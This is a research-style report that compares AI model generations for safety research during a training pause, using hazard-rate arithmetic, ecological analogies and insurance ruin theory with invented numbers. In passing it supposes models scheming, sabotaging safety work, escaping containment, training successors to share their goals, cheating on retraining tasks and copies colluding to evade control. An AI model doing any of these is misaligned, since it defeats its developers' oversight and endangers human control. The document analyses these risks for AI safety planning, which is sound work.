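# Which generation of AI model to run for safety research during a pause: hazard, throughput and the probability of ruin

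## The choice a developer faces during a pause

Frontier AI companies release a more capable model every few months and increasingly use their models for research, including AI safety research. During a pause, a developer stops training more capable models but may keep running the ones it has. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026) and had paused it again by September.

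A developer faces the choice of which model to run for safety research only if the pause leaves computing power for that research. The simplest pause proposed in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. The group would like to reserve some for safety research, but it expects trouble telling that research from work on capabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how fast a laboratory should advance, includes a pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research.

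A developer might enter a pause with several generations of model on its servers and a body of safety work it means to finish before development resumes. We call each generation a tier and order the tiers by capability. A tier's throughput, r, is the useful safety research it completes per month. The developer can give the work to its newest tier or to an older one.

### Reasons for a newer model and for an older one

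A newer model would probably finish the research faster, which would shorten the pause and leave less time for other things to go wrong. It may also be able to do some work that an older model can't. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a burst of safety progress once the systems that matter exist, because researchers can then study them in confinement and use their abilities to speed up the work. He is writing about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but his reasoning seems to apply to smaller advances too. It only partly supports using the newest model as the researcher, because a developer can study that model in a sealed environment while an older one does the research.

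Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* mostly dismisses the speed argument. The essay is about deference, the stage at which people let AI systems do virtually all the safety work and make the strategic decisions, and it recommends deferring to systems only a little above the minimum capability for the job. Such systems would already be very fast, and the slow part would be the months that humans need to understand and verify things. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's share of a project would take people 20 months and human checking takes three. A model 20 times as fast as people does its share in one month, for a total of four. A model 500 times as fast does it in about a day, for a total of just over three months, so a 25-fold increase in speed shortens the project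 by about a quarter.

It is less clear how far this rebuttal applies to a pause. Redwood Research makes an exception for the period before deference, when a considerably more capable model could be worth using if it yields substantially more work at acceptable risk. A developer that still supervises its models during a pause is in that period. The speed argument therefore still applies, but its strength depends on how much calendar time human checking takes up.

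The older tier can do less harm. Redwood Research expects less capable models to be less prone to scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They are also easier to oversee on a given task and would have a harder time taking over if they tried. An older model also has a longer record, which is part of the appeal of proposals to allow only models that finished training some months earlier to do AI research (nine months in the AI Futures Project's example, ideally with an exception for safety research). The public would typically have used such a model for months before it did any research inside the company, giving its faults a chance to surface.

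Redwood Research describes the decision about deference as a comparison of two rates. As capability rises, the risks from inadequate work may fall, while other risks, especially from scheming, rise. Redwood expects the two rates to be hard to compare, both now and when the decision has to be made.

### Ruin, hazard rate and cumulative hazard

Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. Here it means the irreversible loss of human control over AI, which is also what Gan means by catastrophe. If a model breaks out of its test environment, does some damage and is then switched off, the developer has suffered a loss but not ruin. A developer can learn from ordinary losses and offset them with later gains, but no later gain can make up for ruin. On regulation, the AI Futures Project similarly argues that risk assessments have to look ahead, since an evaluation after the fact is no use when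 a single failure is irreversible.

The hazard rate is the chance per month that ruin happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over time. To get from H to a probability, let S be the chance that ruin has not happened so far. In each short interval S shrinks by the hazard rate times S itself, and the solution to that equation is S = e^(−H). The probability of ruin is therefore

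P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of ruin, P, is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. P is less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if ruin has not already happened. H and P are nearly equal when H is small, but the gap widens as H grows. P reaches 75 percent when H is about 1.39, and approaches 1 as H keeps growing.

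The reason to bother with H at all is that hazards from different sources simply add, which probabilities do not.

### Tier hazard and background hazard

The tier hazard, h, is the part of the hazard that comes from running the chosen model. The rest is background hazard, b, which continues whichever tier the developer runs.

Bostrom compares the timing of advanced AI to a heart patient's decision about when to have risky surgery. Waiting may bring a more skilful surgeon, but the untreated disease carries a small daily risk of death, which accumulates. The background hazard in his analysis is largely ordinary mortality, which this report does not count as ruin. His list of ways a pause can go wrong is more relevant here. Development may move underground or to less scrupulous actors, and parties to an agreement may cheat. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that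 AI capabilities jump suddenly when it is lifted. The world also spends longer exposed to the AI it already has.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers what could happen if someone cheated on one proposed international slowdown. Computing power and forbidden software techniques accumulate while the agreement holds, and a single defector that used them in secret could reach superintelligence within a week. The number of companies and countries able to do this also grows over the years. If that is right, b rises during a pause, and treating it as constant makes long pauses look better than they are.

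Theft is an awkward case. Redwood Research counts it as a reason to train only less capable models, since a stolen weak model does less damage. But in a pause the training has already happened. If the newest model's weights sit on the company's servers, a thief can take them whether or not the model is doing research that month, so most of the theft risk belongs in b. (Running the model more widely may give thieves more openings, and that extra part belongs in h.)

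Background hazard can reverse the choice of tier. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the older tier needs 24 months at a tier hazard of 0.1 percent a month, and the newer tier needs 8 months at 0.5 percent. Background hazard is 0.2 percent a month.

| Tier | Months | H from the tier | H from the background | Total H | Probability of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 24 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 6.9% |
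| Newer | 8 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 5.4% |

The older model is safer if only tier hazard is counted, with a risk of 2.4 percent against 3.9 percent for the newer model. Once background hazard is included, the newer model is safer, even though running it is five times as dangerous per month.

### State hazard and step hazard

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which come from being in a certain state, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because a collision becomes likelier the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them. The size of a step risk generally does not depend on how long the transition takes.

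Gan applies the distinction to AI models. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates each month the model runs. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with the capability gained, regardless of speed. Slowing development therefore adds state hazard without changing step hazard. During a pause, state hazard keeps accumulating while step hazard stops growing until development resumes.

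For the developer, tier hazard is a state hazard, and the choice of tier determines how much of it accumulates each month. The developer still faces the step hazard when the pause ends. Safety research during the pause is supposed to reduce that step hazard. If it didn't, the pause would be hard to justify, because it would add state hazard with no benefit.

The categories overlap in some cases. A rival that keeps training takes its own steps, which count toward the pausing developer's monthly background hazard. If the newest tier finished training the week before the pause began, its first month of real access to the company's systems looks much like a step, even though nobody has trained anything new.

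### Two routes to ruin

A tier can cause ruin by acting against its developers. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, tests whether an AI research assistant inside a frontier company sabotages work on safety, security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend). Such sabotage raises the risk from the current model and later ones. A scheming model with enough access might also escape, or train its successor to share its goals.

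Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine the other route in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, where they assume that the research model is not scheming and ask what could still go wrong. In the programme they describe, one generation of AI agents works with human researchers to estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new generation. The danger is that the estimate is convincing but wrong.

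They see two main sources of such errors. One is that nobody can measure the alignment of a powerful system directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the powerful system. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable. Since training rewards models for work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people do not notice.

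Safety research can also mislead when its evidence is correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe but share an assumption nobody has questioned. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a one in five chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is about one in ten million. If every paper depends entirely on the shared assumption, the chance is one in five.

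Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) also treats evaluation failures separately from scheming, a distinction that matters for the choice of tier. Monitoring a model for hostile intent does nothing about honest mistakes. A model that turns on its developers can cause ruin in any month it is running, so that risk fits a monthly tier hazard. Mistaken research does its damage after the pause, when the developer trusts the successor, so that risk is a step hazard and depends on how much unchecked work went into the decision rather than on how many months it took.

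An older tier offers less protection on this route than its record might suggest. It produces less output, and that output is easier to check, so reviewers are less rushed, but a weaker researcher may also overlook problems that a stronger one would find. Bowkis and colleagues also mention the possibility that the agents and humans together fail to find a way to align the next model, and know that they have failed. The developer avoids ruin in this case if it acts on that knowledge, but the pause continues and background hazard keeps accumulating.

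### What the available evidence can show

A developer most needs to know the monthly chance of ruin from running a particular tier. Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice, but none measures that chance.

Mathematical theory from insurance and betting gives exact results for assumed values of the hazards, but it does not establish what the actual values are. No published work appears to apply the insurance mathematics of ruin to the choice of model during a pause, so any conclusions it yields about that choice rest on assumptions.

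Calibrated simulations put numbers into a model of the whole process, which is a good way to find out which unknown matters most. In Gan's simulation, that unknown is safety productivity, or how much a month of safety research lowers later hazard. He notes that nobody has measured it in those units. The numbers in his scenario come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and using them in a simulation does not make them more reliable.

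Experiments can measure throughput, at least on tasks with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems retrained other models to remove known faults, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs for possible cheating. Without benchmarks, according to the same paper, such automated researchers have nothing to improve against. Most of the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues lack a score, so a high measured throughput may overstate how much a tier contributes to determining whether a successor is safe.

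Incidents can establish that a kind of behaviour happens outside planned tests, and sometimes roughly how often. No ruin has occurred, but that is only weak evidence that the hazard is low. Two years of running a tier without ruin rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only hazard rates above about 12 percent a month. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent a month would take 25 years. The older model's longer record therefore provides some evidence about lesser misconduct, from which one can try to infer the risk of ruin, but it is almost useless as a direct estimate of the hazard.

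That leaves expert judgement as the only direct source of estimates for the probability of ruin. The AI Futures Project proposes having outside assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk over a coming period, then taking a weighted average of the estimates. It concedes that the scheme depends on the assessors' accuracy and that companies will press them to give low estimates.

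## Theory: comparing tiers by hazard per unit of research

Suppose assessors gave a developer hazard estimates that it trusted. It could then compare its tiers with a short calculation.

Let W be the amount of safety research the developer means to finish before development resumes, in the same units as throughput. A tier with throughput r takes W/r months over it. The total hazard in each of those months is h + b, so the cumulative hazard over the whole job is

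H = W(h + b)/r.

The probability of ruin, 1 − e^(−H), rises with H, so the tier with the lowest H also has the lowest probability of ruin. Because W is the same for every tier, the best tier is the one with the lowest hazard per unit of research, (h + b)/r. A larger research programme raises the probability of ruin for every tier but doesn't change which tier is best.

Ecologists use nearly the same rule for animals that may meet a predator whenever they feed. Gilliam (1982), in *Habitat Use and Competitive Bottlenecks in Size-structured Fish Populations*, showed that a young animal in a stable population does best in the habitat with the lowest ratio of mortality to growth. If it minimised mortality alone, it would do best not to grow at all. *The Many Faces of Fear* gives the example of juvenile bluegill sunfish, which leave open water, where food is better, for shallows that are safer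 from largemouth bass. In computer science, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for Speed Scaling with Sleep State* (2014) similarly describes a processor's "critical speed", at which it uses the least energy per unit of work.

None of this is evidence about AI, but ecologists have had decades to find out where the rule fails, and some of those failures apply to AI too.

### Three invented tiers

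Take a developer with three tiers and 24 units of research to finish. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Tier | Throughput (units a month) | Tier hazard (a month) | Months needed | Ruin if b = 0 | Ruin if b = 0.5% | Ruin if b = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 1 | 0.02% | 24 | 0.5% | 11.7% | 38% |
| Middle | 3 | 0.2% | 8 | 1.6% | 5.4% | 16% |
| Newest | 8 | 2% | 3 | 5.8% | 7.2% | 11% |

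For the middle tier at b = 0.5 percent, H is 8 × (0.002 + 0.005) = 0.056, which gives a 5.4 percent probability of ruin.

With no background hazard, the oldest tier is the best choice by a wide margin. At a background hazard of 0.5 percent a month, the middle tier is best and the oldest is worst, because using the oldest exposes the developer for two years to dangers the model didn't cause. At 2 percent, the newest tier is best, even though running it is 100 times as dangerous per month as running the oldest.

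Moving to a faster tier lowers the total hazard when the background hazard avoided by finishing sooner exceeds the tier hazard added. Moving from the oldest tier to the middle one saves 16 months and raises the cumulative tier hazard from 0.0048 to 0.016. That increase of 0.0112 is 0.07 percent for each month saved, so the move lowers the total hazard if b, the monthly background hazard, is higher than that. Moving from the middle tier to the newest saves only five months and adds 0.044, so b must exceed 0.88 percent. The middle tier is therefore best when b is between 0.07 and 0.88 percent, a more than tenfold range.

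Gilliam noticed the same effect in fish. Adding the same constant to the mortality in two habitats can lead an animal to choose the more dangerous one, but multiplying all mortality by a constant doesn't change its choice. So if assessors underestimate every hazard by the same factor, including the background hazard, the developer still picks the right tier, although its estimate of the probability of ruin will be badly wrong.

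### Which background hazard counts

The calculation counts background hazard only until the research is finished, but the hazard will probably continue afterwards. Suppose it continues at a lower rate, b′. Over a long enough period, the developer incurs at least b′ every month, whichever tier it chooses. Finishing a month sooner therefore reduces background hazard by only b − b′, so the quantity to minimise is (h + b − b′)/r.

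This can change which tier the developer should run. If background hazard is 2 percent a month during the pause and 1.5 percent afterwards, b should be the difference, 0.5 percent, and the developer should run the middle tier rather than the newest. If finishing the work did not change background hazard, b would be zero and the oldest tier would be the best choice. The hazard from a rival's secret programme, for example, counts towards b only to the extent that finishing sooner reduces it, perhaps because the research itself lowers later hazard.

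Delay can also do harm other than ruin, such as making benefits arrive late. Gilliam's work includes a similar effect. In a growing population, an animal that matures late contributes a smaller share of the next generation, so the population's growth rate is added to mortality in the numerator of the ratio. Gilliam concluded that animals in growing populations should be bolder. A developer that treated each month of delay as losing 1 percent of the value of success would add one percentage point to b. In the example, with a true background hazard of 0.5 percent, that moves the developer from the middle tier to the newest and raises the probability of ruin from 5.4 to 7.2 percent. The developer might argue that earlier benefits justify the added risk, but it would no longer be minimising the probability of ruin.

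### How dangerous a tier is acceptable

A developer has only a few tiers, but treating capability as continuous gives a useful formula. Suppose tier hazard h rises with throughput r as h = c·r^η, where c is a constant. The exponent η is the hazard elasticity, so a tier with 1 percent more throughput has about η percent more hazard.

Consider a move to a tier that is 1 percent faster. It cuts the time needed by about 1 percent. It also raises the total monthly hazard by η percent of h. The two effects cancel when η percent of h equals 1 percent of h + b, or ηh = h + b. Solving for h gives the acceptable tier hazard,

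h* = b/(η − 1).

A developer gains by moving to a faster tier if the hazard of its current tier is below h*, and by moving to a slower tier if that hazard is above h*.

| η | Doubling throughput multiplies tier hazard by | Acceptable tier hazard | If b = 0.5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2b | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | b | 0.5% |
| 3 | 8 | b/2 | 0.25% |

The developer should run a model that accounts for 1/η of the total hazard. With η at 2, the model should be about as dangerous as everything else put together. If danger climbs more steeply, with η at 3, the model's share should be only a third. With η at 1.5, it should be two thirds, because a slower model would reduce the hazard only slightly and make the research take much longer.

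The invented tiers have an elasticity a little above 2. At a background hazard of 0.5 percent, the formula gives an acceptable tier hazard of about 0.4 percent. No tier has that hazard, so the developer has to compare the middle tier, at 0.2 percent, with the newest, at 2 percent.

The formula for h* doesn't include the constant c. If every tier were ten times as dangerous as the developer thought, the acceptable hazard h* would stay the same, and the developer would have to use a slower model to meet it. With η at 2, throughput would fall to about a third, so the cumulative hazard would roughly triple. h* is therefore a guide to choosing a tier, but a low h* doesn't make the whole project safe.

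*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) addresses the related problem of when to deploy a superintelligent system if waiting makes deployment safer but humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction, b, in the meantime. If only survival matters and waiting shrinks the deployment risk at a constant rate k, the highest deployment risk worth taking is b/(b + k). Like h*, this threshold rises with the background risk.

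When η is 1 or less, there is no acceptable maximum. A tier that is 1 percent faster then raises tier hazard by at most 1 percent. Because b doesn't rise at all, total hazard goes up by less than 1 percent while the time falls by about 1 percent. The strongest tier always wins. (If η is exactly 1 and there is no background hazard, all tiers tie.)

η could be 1. This would be true if each research task carried the same small chance of disaster whichever model did it, because tier hazard would then rise in proportion to throughput. Redwood Research expects weaker models to be less prone to scheming, which suggests that η is above 1 but doesn't show by how much.

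Running more copies of one model also looks like η = 1, at least at first. Doubling the number of copies doubles the rate of work and perhaps the hazard rate, so the model's total hazard over the job stays the same and the background exposure halves. A developer that has chosen a tier therefore has little reason to limit the number of copies until there are too many for people to supervise, or until the copies can help one another evade control. Hazard then rises faster than throughput.

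### From a risk budget to a monthly limit

A developer or regulator may prefer to start from the total risk it will accept. Call that ε. Keeping the probability of ruin at or below ε means keeping H at or below −ln(1 − ε). Since H is W(h + b)/r, the monthly limit is

h + b ≤ −ln(1 − ε) · r/W.

The limit is proportional to throughput, so a model that finishes in an eighth of the time can be eight times as dangerous per month without exceeding its limit. With a budget of 6 percent and a background hazard of 0.5 percent, the invented tiers compare as follows.

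| Tier | Monthly limit | Actual total hazard | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.26% | 0.52% | No |
| Middle | 0.77% | 0.70% | Yes |
| Newest | 2.06% | 2.50% | No |

The oldest tier has the lowest monthly hazard but fails by the widest margin. Background hazard alone is nearly twice the tier's limit, so the tier would miss the budget even if the model were perfectly safe.

A single monthly hazard cap for all tiers can forbid a tier with a lower overall chance of ruin than the one it allows. If a regulator capped total hazard at 0.6 percent a month, only the oldest tier would comply, with an 11.7 percent chance of ruin. The cap would forbid the middle tier, whose chance of ruin is 5.4 percent. At a background hazard of 2 percent, a cap of 2.1 percent would again allow only the oldest tier, and the developer would face a 38 percent chance of ruin, compared with 11 percent for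 the newest tier.

The AI Futures Project gives a cap of this kind, 1 percent a month for each company, as an example of a regulatory threshold. Gan points out that such a cap guarantees little by itself. His calibrated scenario has a ceiling of 4.9 percent a month, and staying under it for 30 months guarantees only that the probability of catastrophe is at most about 77 percent. The risk in his simulations is far lower because hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time. He notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly.

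Nuclear plants have experience with both kinds of limit. *Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, explains how operators track the risk of taking equipment out of service for maintenance. They multiply the increase in the rate of core damage by how long it lasts. One example threshold is an increase that would add a one-in-a-million risk of core damage over seven days, or about 5 in 100,000 a year. Most American utilities are moving from limits on the current rate to limits on the accumulated total.

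Two details of the nuclear practice would cause problems in a pause. First, operators count only the risk above the plant's baseline, which makes sense because the baseline continues whether or not anyone repairs a pump. A developer that counted only tier hazard would leave out the danger of taking longer and tend to choose the slowest model. Second, operators need a rule for resetting the total to zero, sometimes every week. If a developer reset its total every month, the budget would become a monthly cap again.

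One nuclear rule might be worth copying. Under some licences, a plant must restore out-of-service equipment before the added risk reaches one in 100,000, and within 30 days however low the calculated risk. The fixed time limit offers some protection if the calculation is wrong.

### If the amount of work isn't fixed

Nobody knows in advance how much research is enough, but this uncertainty alone doesn't affect which tier to choose. For any given W, the tier with the smallest (h + b)/r has the lowest probability of ruin, so it also has the lowest average probability over any spread of possible values of W. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a society that has a fixed chance in each period of leaving a dangerous era, and otherwise risks extinction. If the developer's research ended at random in a similar way, after 24 units on average, the middle tier's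 probability of ruin at b = 0.5 percent would be 5.3 percent instead of 5.4.

The argument holds only if W is the same for every tier. A stronger model might add to the work by uncovering problems that a weaker one missed, or halve it by finding a shortcut.

The rule is less reliable when there is a fixed end date. Ludwig and Rowe (1990), in *Life-History Strategies for Energy Gain and Predator Avoidance Under Time Constraints*, studied animals that must reproduce on a set date and leave more offspring the larger they are by then. For these animals, minimising mortality per unit of growth is not the best strategy, because the right habitat depends on the time left and the animal's current size. Just before the date, a small animal should usually choose the richer, riskier habitat, since a little extra growth greatly improves its prospects. A large animal should choose the safer one because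 it has more to lose.

Some pauses would have an end date, for instance because an agreement expires. Background hazard then accumulates for the same number of months whichever tier the developer runs, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the three-tier developer has exactly 12 months for its 24 units. The oldest tier can't finish in that time. The middle tier could finish in eight months and then stand idle, for a cumulative tier hazard of 0.016. But six months on the oldest tier and six on the middle one also complete 24 units, with a cumulative tier hazard of 0.0132. Without the end date, mixing tiers on interchangeable work never helps, because running every unit on the tier with the lowest hazard per unit minimizes the total.

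If the developer can't finish by the deadline, it has to decide how much the last few units of research are worth. By Ludwig and Rowe's reasoning, a developer that is far behind near the end of the pause may have good reason to bring in a stronger model, and one that has nearly finished may have good reason to switch back to the weaker one. The parallel is loose, because growth itself helps protect an animal from predators in their model, while half-finished safety research may not protect anyone.

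### If quality differs between tiers

Throughput counts useful research, so in principle r already accounts for quality. But a developer may count experiments or papers instead, and a weaker model's output may include more worthless work. At b = 0.5 percent, the middle tier loses its lead over the newest if about a quarter of its apparent output is useless and all of the newest tier's output is useful.

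Worthless work that reviewers throw out costs only time. Dividing by throughput doesn't capture the mistakes that reviewers accept, so the developer has to add those separately, as a step hazard q for each tier:

H = W(h + b)/r + q.

In the example, H is 0.056 for the middle tier and 0.075 for the newest, a difference of 0.019. If the middle tier's undetected mistakes added about two percentage points more risk than the newest tier's, the newest would be safer overall. But the newest tier's undetected mistakes could just as easily add more risk than the middle tier's, since a stronger model may write wrong arguments whose errors are harder to spot.

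### If the hazards change over time

When hazards vary, the developer has to add them up month by month. *Dining in danger*, a 2024 model of fish behaviour, treats the ratio of growth to mortality as an exact measure of fitness in a stable environment and a good estimate in a varying one. This supports comparing tiers by hazard per unit of research if hazards fluctuate around an average, but gives much less support if they keep rising.

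Suppose background hazard rises during the pause, as Forethought's argument implies, starting at 0.5 percent a month and increasing by 0.1 percentage points each month. The probability of ruin is then 34 percent for the oldest tier, 8.4 percent for the middle and 7.6 percent for the newest. The newest tier is therefore the safest, whereas the middle tier would be safest if background hazard stayed at 0.5 percent. The size of the job also matters, because a longer programme extends into months when the hazard is higher.

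A tier's hazard can change too. The developer can treat any extra danger in a new model's first weeks as a fixed amount of hazard added once, when the model is introduced. Spread over a long programme, this adds little hazard per unit of research, but on a job of a few weeks it could determine which tier is safer by that measure.

Human checking also creates periods when the model has no research to run, and a fast, dangerous model is a good choice only if the developer can switch it off during them. Suppose b is 2 percent, and people need four months to check the research whichever tier produced it. If the developer leaves the model running during those months, the newest tier's probability of ruin rises to 24.4 percent, slightly worse than the middle tier's 23.2 percent. If the developer switches it off, the probability is 18.1 percent for the newest tier and 22.6 percent for the middle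 tier.

### Work that an older tier cannot do

If a tier can't do a task at all, its throughput on that task is zero and its hazard per unit of research is infinite, so extra time doesn't help.

Such tasks are probably not a random sample of safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that research is easier to automate when success has a clear measure and there are plenty of papers and code to learn from, and that AI systems are weaker at new insights. Where computing power is the bottleneck, extra labour may also speed up research less, which would narrow the gap in throughput between tiers.

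A developer can handle this by choosing a tier for each kind of task. Suppose that b is 0.5 percent, 20 of the 24 units are routine, and only the newest tier can do the other four. Using the newest tier for everything carries a 7.2 percent risk of ruin. The risk falls to 5.7 percent if the middle tier does the routine work first and the newest tier then spends two weeks on the rest. Similarly, Gilliam's rule applies separately at each size of fish, so a bluegill may change habitat more than once as it grows.

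The split works only if the developer can tell in advance which tasks are hard. If an older model fails visibly, the developer loses some time, but if it gives a plausible answer to a question beyond its ability, that adds to q.

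## Theory: surplus processes and the mathematics of insurance ruin

Comparing tiers by hazard per unit of research leaves out every setback short of ruin. A developer can survive many such setbacks if it recovers from them faster than they occur. Insurers have the same problem with claims, and actuaries have studied it for more than a century.

### The Cramér–Lundberg model

Grandell (1991), in *Finite time ruin probabilities and martingales*, traces the general ideas to the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg in 1903. Lundberg and the mathematician Harald Cramér obtained the main results in 1926 and 1930.

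In their model, an insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the chance of a claim in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one came. Claim sizes are independent of one another, with mean μ. If N claims of sizes X₁, X₂, …, X_N have arrived by time t, the reserve is

U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N).

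Ruin happens when U(t) first drops below zero.

Claims cost the insurer λμ a month on average, so it needs c to exceed λμ. Actuaries call this the net profit condition, and they measure the margin by the loading,

θ = c/(λμ) − 1.

*Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) notes that eventual ruin is certain unless the loading is positive. Ruin is certain even when income exactly matches average claims, because random swings around a flat trend eventually exceed any reserve.

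With a positive loading, the insurer may survive forever. How much a larger reserve helps depends on the adjustment coefficient R, the positive solution of

λ(M(R) − 1) = cR,

where M(R) is the average of e^(RX) over the possible claim sizes X. Large claims count heavily in that average, so R is small when claims are large or the loading is thin.

### Lundberg's inequality

The probability of ever being ruined, ψ(u), is at most e^(−Ru). Grandell gives a short proof by the actuary Hans Gerber. The proof tracks e^(−RU(t)), which is close to zero when the reserve is large and rises above 1 when the reserve is negative. Premiums lower this quantity and claims raise it. The equation for R makes the two effects cancel on average, so the average stays at its starting value, e^(−Ru).

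Now stop the clock at the moment of ruin or at some later date, whichever comes first. In every case that ended in ruin, the quantity is at least 1. If those cases had a total probability above e^(−Ru), they alone would push the average above e^(−Ru), which is impossible. The same holds for any date, however distant, so

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru).

The inequality becomes an exact formula when claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small claims are common and each extra unit of size is less likely by the same factor. A claim that empties the reserve then overshoots zero by μ on average, however large the reserve was just before. Allowing for the overshoot gives

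ψ(u) = e^(−Ru)/(1 + θ), with R = θ/(μ(1 + θ)).

### How thin margins behave

Suppose losses arrive once a month on average, their sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 unit, income is 1.2 units a month, and the reserve is 10 units. Then θ is 0.2 and R is 1/6. Lundberg's inequality gives an upper bound of 19 percent on the probability of ruin, and the exact probability is 15.7 percent.

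| Losses a month | Loading | Ruin with a reserve of 10 | Ruin with a reserve of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The insurer's income exceeds its average losses by only 0.2 units a month. A 10 percent rise in the loss rate halves that margin and raises the probability of ruin from 16 to 40 percent, slightly more than losing half the reserve at the start would (36 percent). A 20 percent rise eliminates the margin and makes ruin certain.

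These are probabilities of ruin at any time in the future, but a pause is short. Grandell reproduces exact values for the same reserve over limited periods. At a loading of 20 percent, the probability of ruin is 2.4 percent in the first 10 months and about 14 percent in the first 100. When ruin happens, it happens after 47 months on average.

The loading has little effect on the probability of ruin over a short period. If income falls enough to cut the loading to 5 percent, the probability of ruin within 10 months rises from 2.4 to 3.7 percent, while the probability of eventual ruin rises from 16 to 59 percent. A developer planning a pause of a few months should therefore care mostly about its starting reserve and the size and frequency of losses. The net profit condition becomes important if the pause lasts much longer.

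### Mapping the model to a pause

The following analogy uses invented numbers. A developer's reserve is everything that lets it absorb an incident and carry on. This includes its lead over less careful rivals, the margin by which its containment exceeds what its models can do, and permission from governments, staff and the public to continue. Its income is safety progress that restores this margin, such as better monitoring, and its losses are recoverable incidents.

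In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a similar distinction on the scale of society. A "decisive" catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller disruptions wear down institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. A hazard rate resembles the decisive case, and a surplus process resembles the accumulative one.

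Emptying the reserve is not quite the same as ruin, though. A developer that loses permission to continue loses its research programme, but the world could even be safer if nobody else takes over the work. If the developer uses up its containment margin, the next escape may be permanent. Using a single number for the reserve hides this difference and assumes that a month of lead can make up for a weaker sandbox.

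### Two ways for a tier to be faster

Suppose a newer tier does safety research twice as fast and so doubles the developer's income, from 1.2 to 2.4 units a month. It also does twice as much damage per month on average. The effect on the probability of ruin depends on whether the extra damage comes from more incidents or from larger ones.

If incidents are twice as frequent but no larger, the probability of eventual ruin is still 16 percent. Chen (2024) points out in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance* that with exponential losses and a fixed loading, this probability doesn't depend on the incident rate λ. The faster tier goes through the same surplus process in half the time. If the pause ends when a set amount of research is complete, the two tiers are equally safe. If it lasts a set number of months, the faster tier is more dangerous, because it reaches a 2.4 percent chance of ruin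 in five months instead of ten.

If incidents are equally frequent but twice as large, the probability of eventual ruin is 36 percent. Every amount except the reserve has doubled, which has the same effect as halving the reserve. A developer that only counted incidents would see no difference between this tier and the old one.

The comparison changes if the reserve shrinks on its own. Lead time shrinks this way whenever a rival keeps working through the pause, and public patience may too. The next table shows each tier's income after subtracting a fixed monthly loss.

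| Tier | Ruin with no erosion | Ruin with erosion of 0.1 a month | Ruin with erosion of 0.2 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 16% | 37% | 100% |
| Newer, incidents twice as frequent | 16% | 24% | 37% |
| Newer, incidents twice as large | 36% | 45% | 58% |

Erosion works against the older tier much as background hazard does. When erosion exceeds about 0.13 units a month, even the tier with larger incidents is safer than the older one. At 0.2 units a month, the older tier's research only just replaces what incidents and erosion remove, so the developer eventually runs out of margin.

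Also unlike an insurer, a developer probably can't store margin without limit. After a good decade, an insurer can have a reserve so large that its later chance of ruin is negligible, but a good year of safety research doesn't give a developer unlimited permission to have accidents. Suppose the developer's reserve is capped at its starting level of 10 units, and any income above the cap is lost. Ruin is then certain in the long run, even with a 20 percent loading, and takes about 106 months on average. If the cap and the starting reserve are both 20 units, the average is about 870 months. Over long periods, a capped reserve therefore behaves like a constant hazard rate, though a very low one if the cap is high.

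### Events that no reserve covers

Some events would end human control whatever margin the developer had built up. If these occur at a hazard rate h, independently of the recoverable incidents, the probability of surviving T months is

e^(−hT) × (the probability that the reserve lasts T months).

A larger reserve raises only the second factor. If we add a decisive event with a monthly chance h of 0.5 percent to the original example, the probability of ruin over 100 months is 48 percent. Doubling the reserve lowers it to at most 41 percent, and an unlimited reserve would lower it only to 39 percent. Halving h with the original reserve would lower it to 33 percent.

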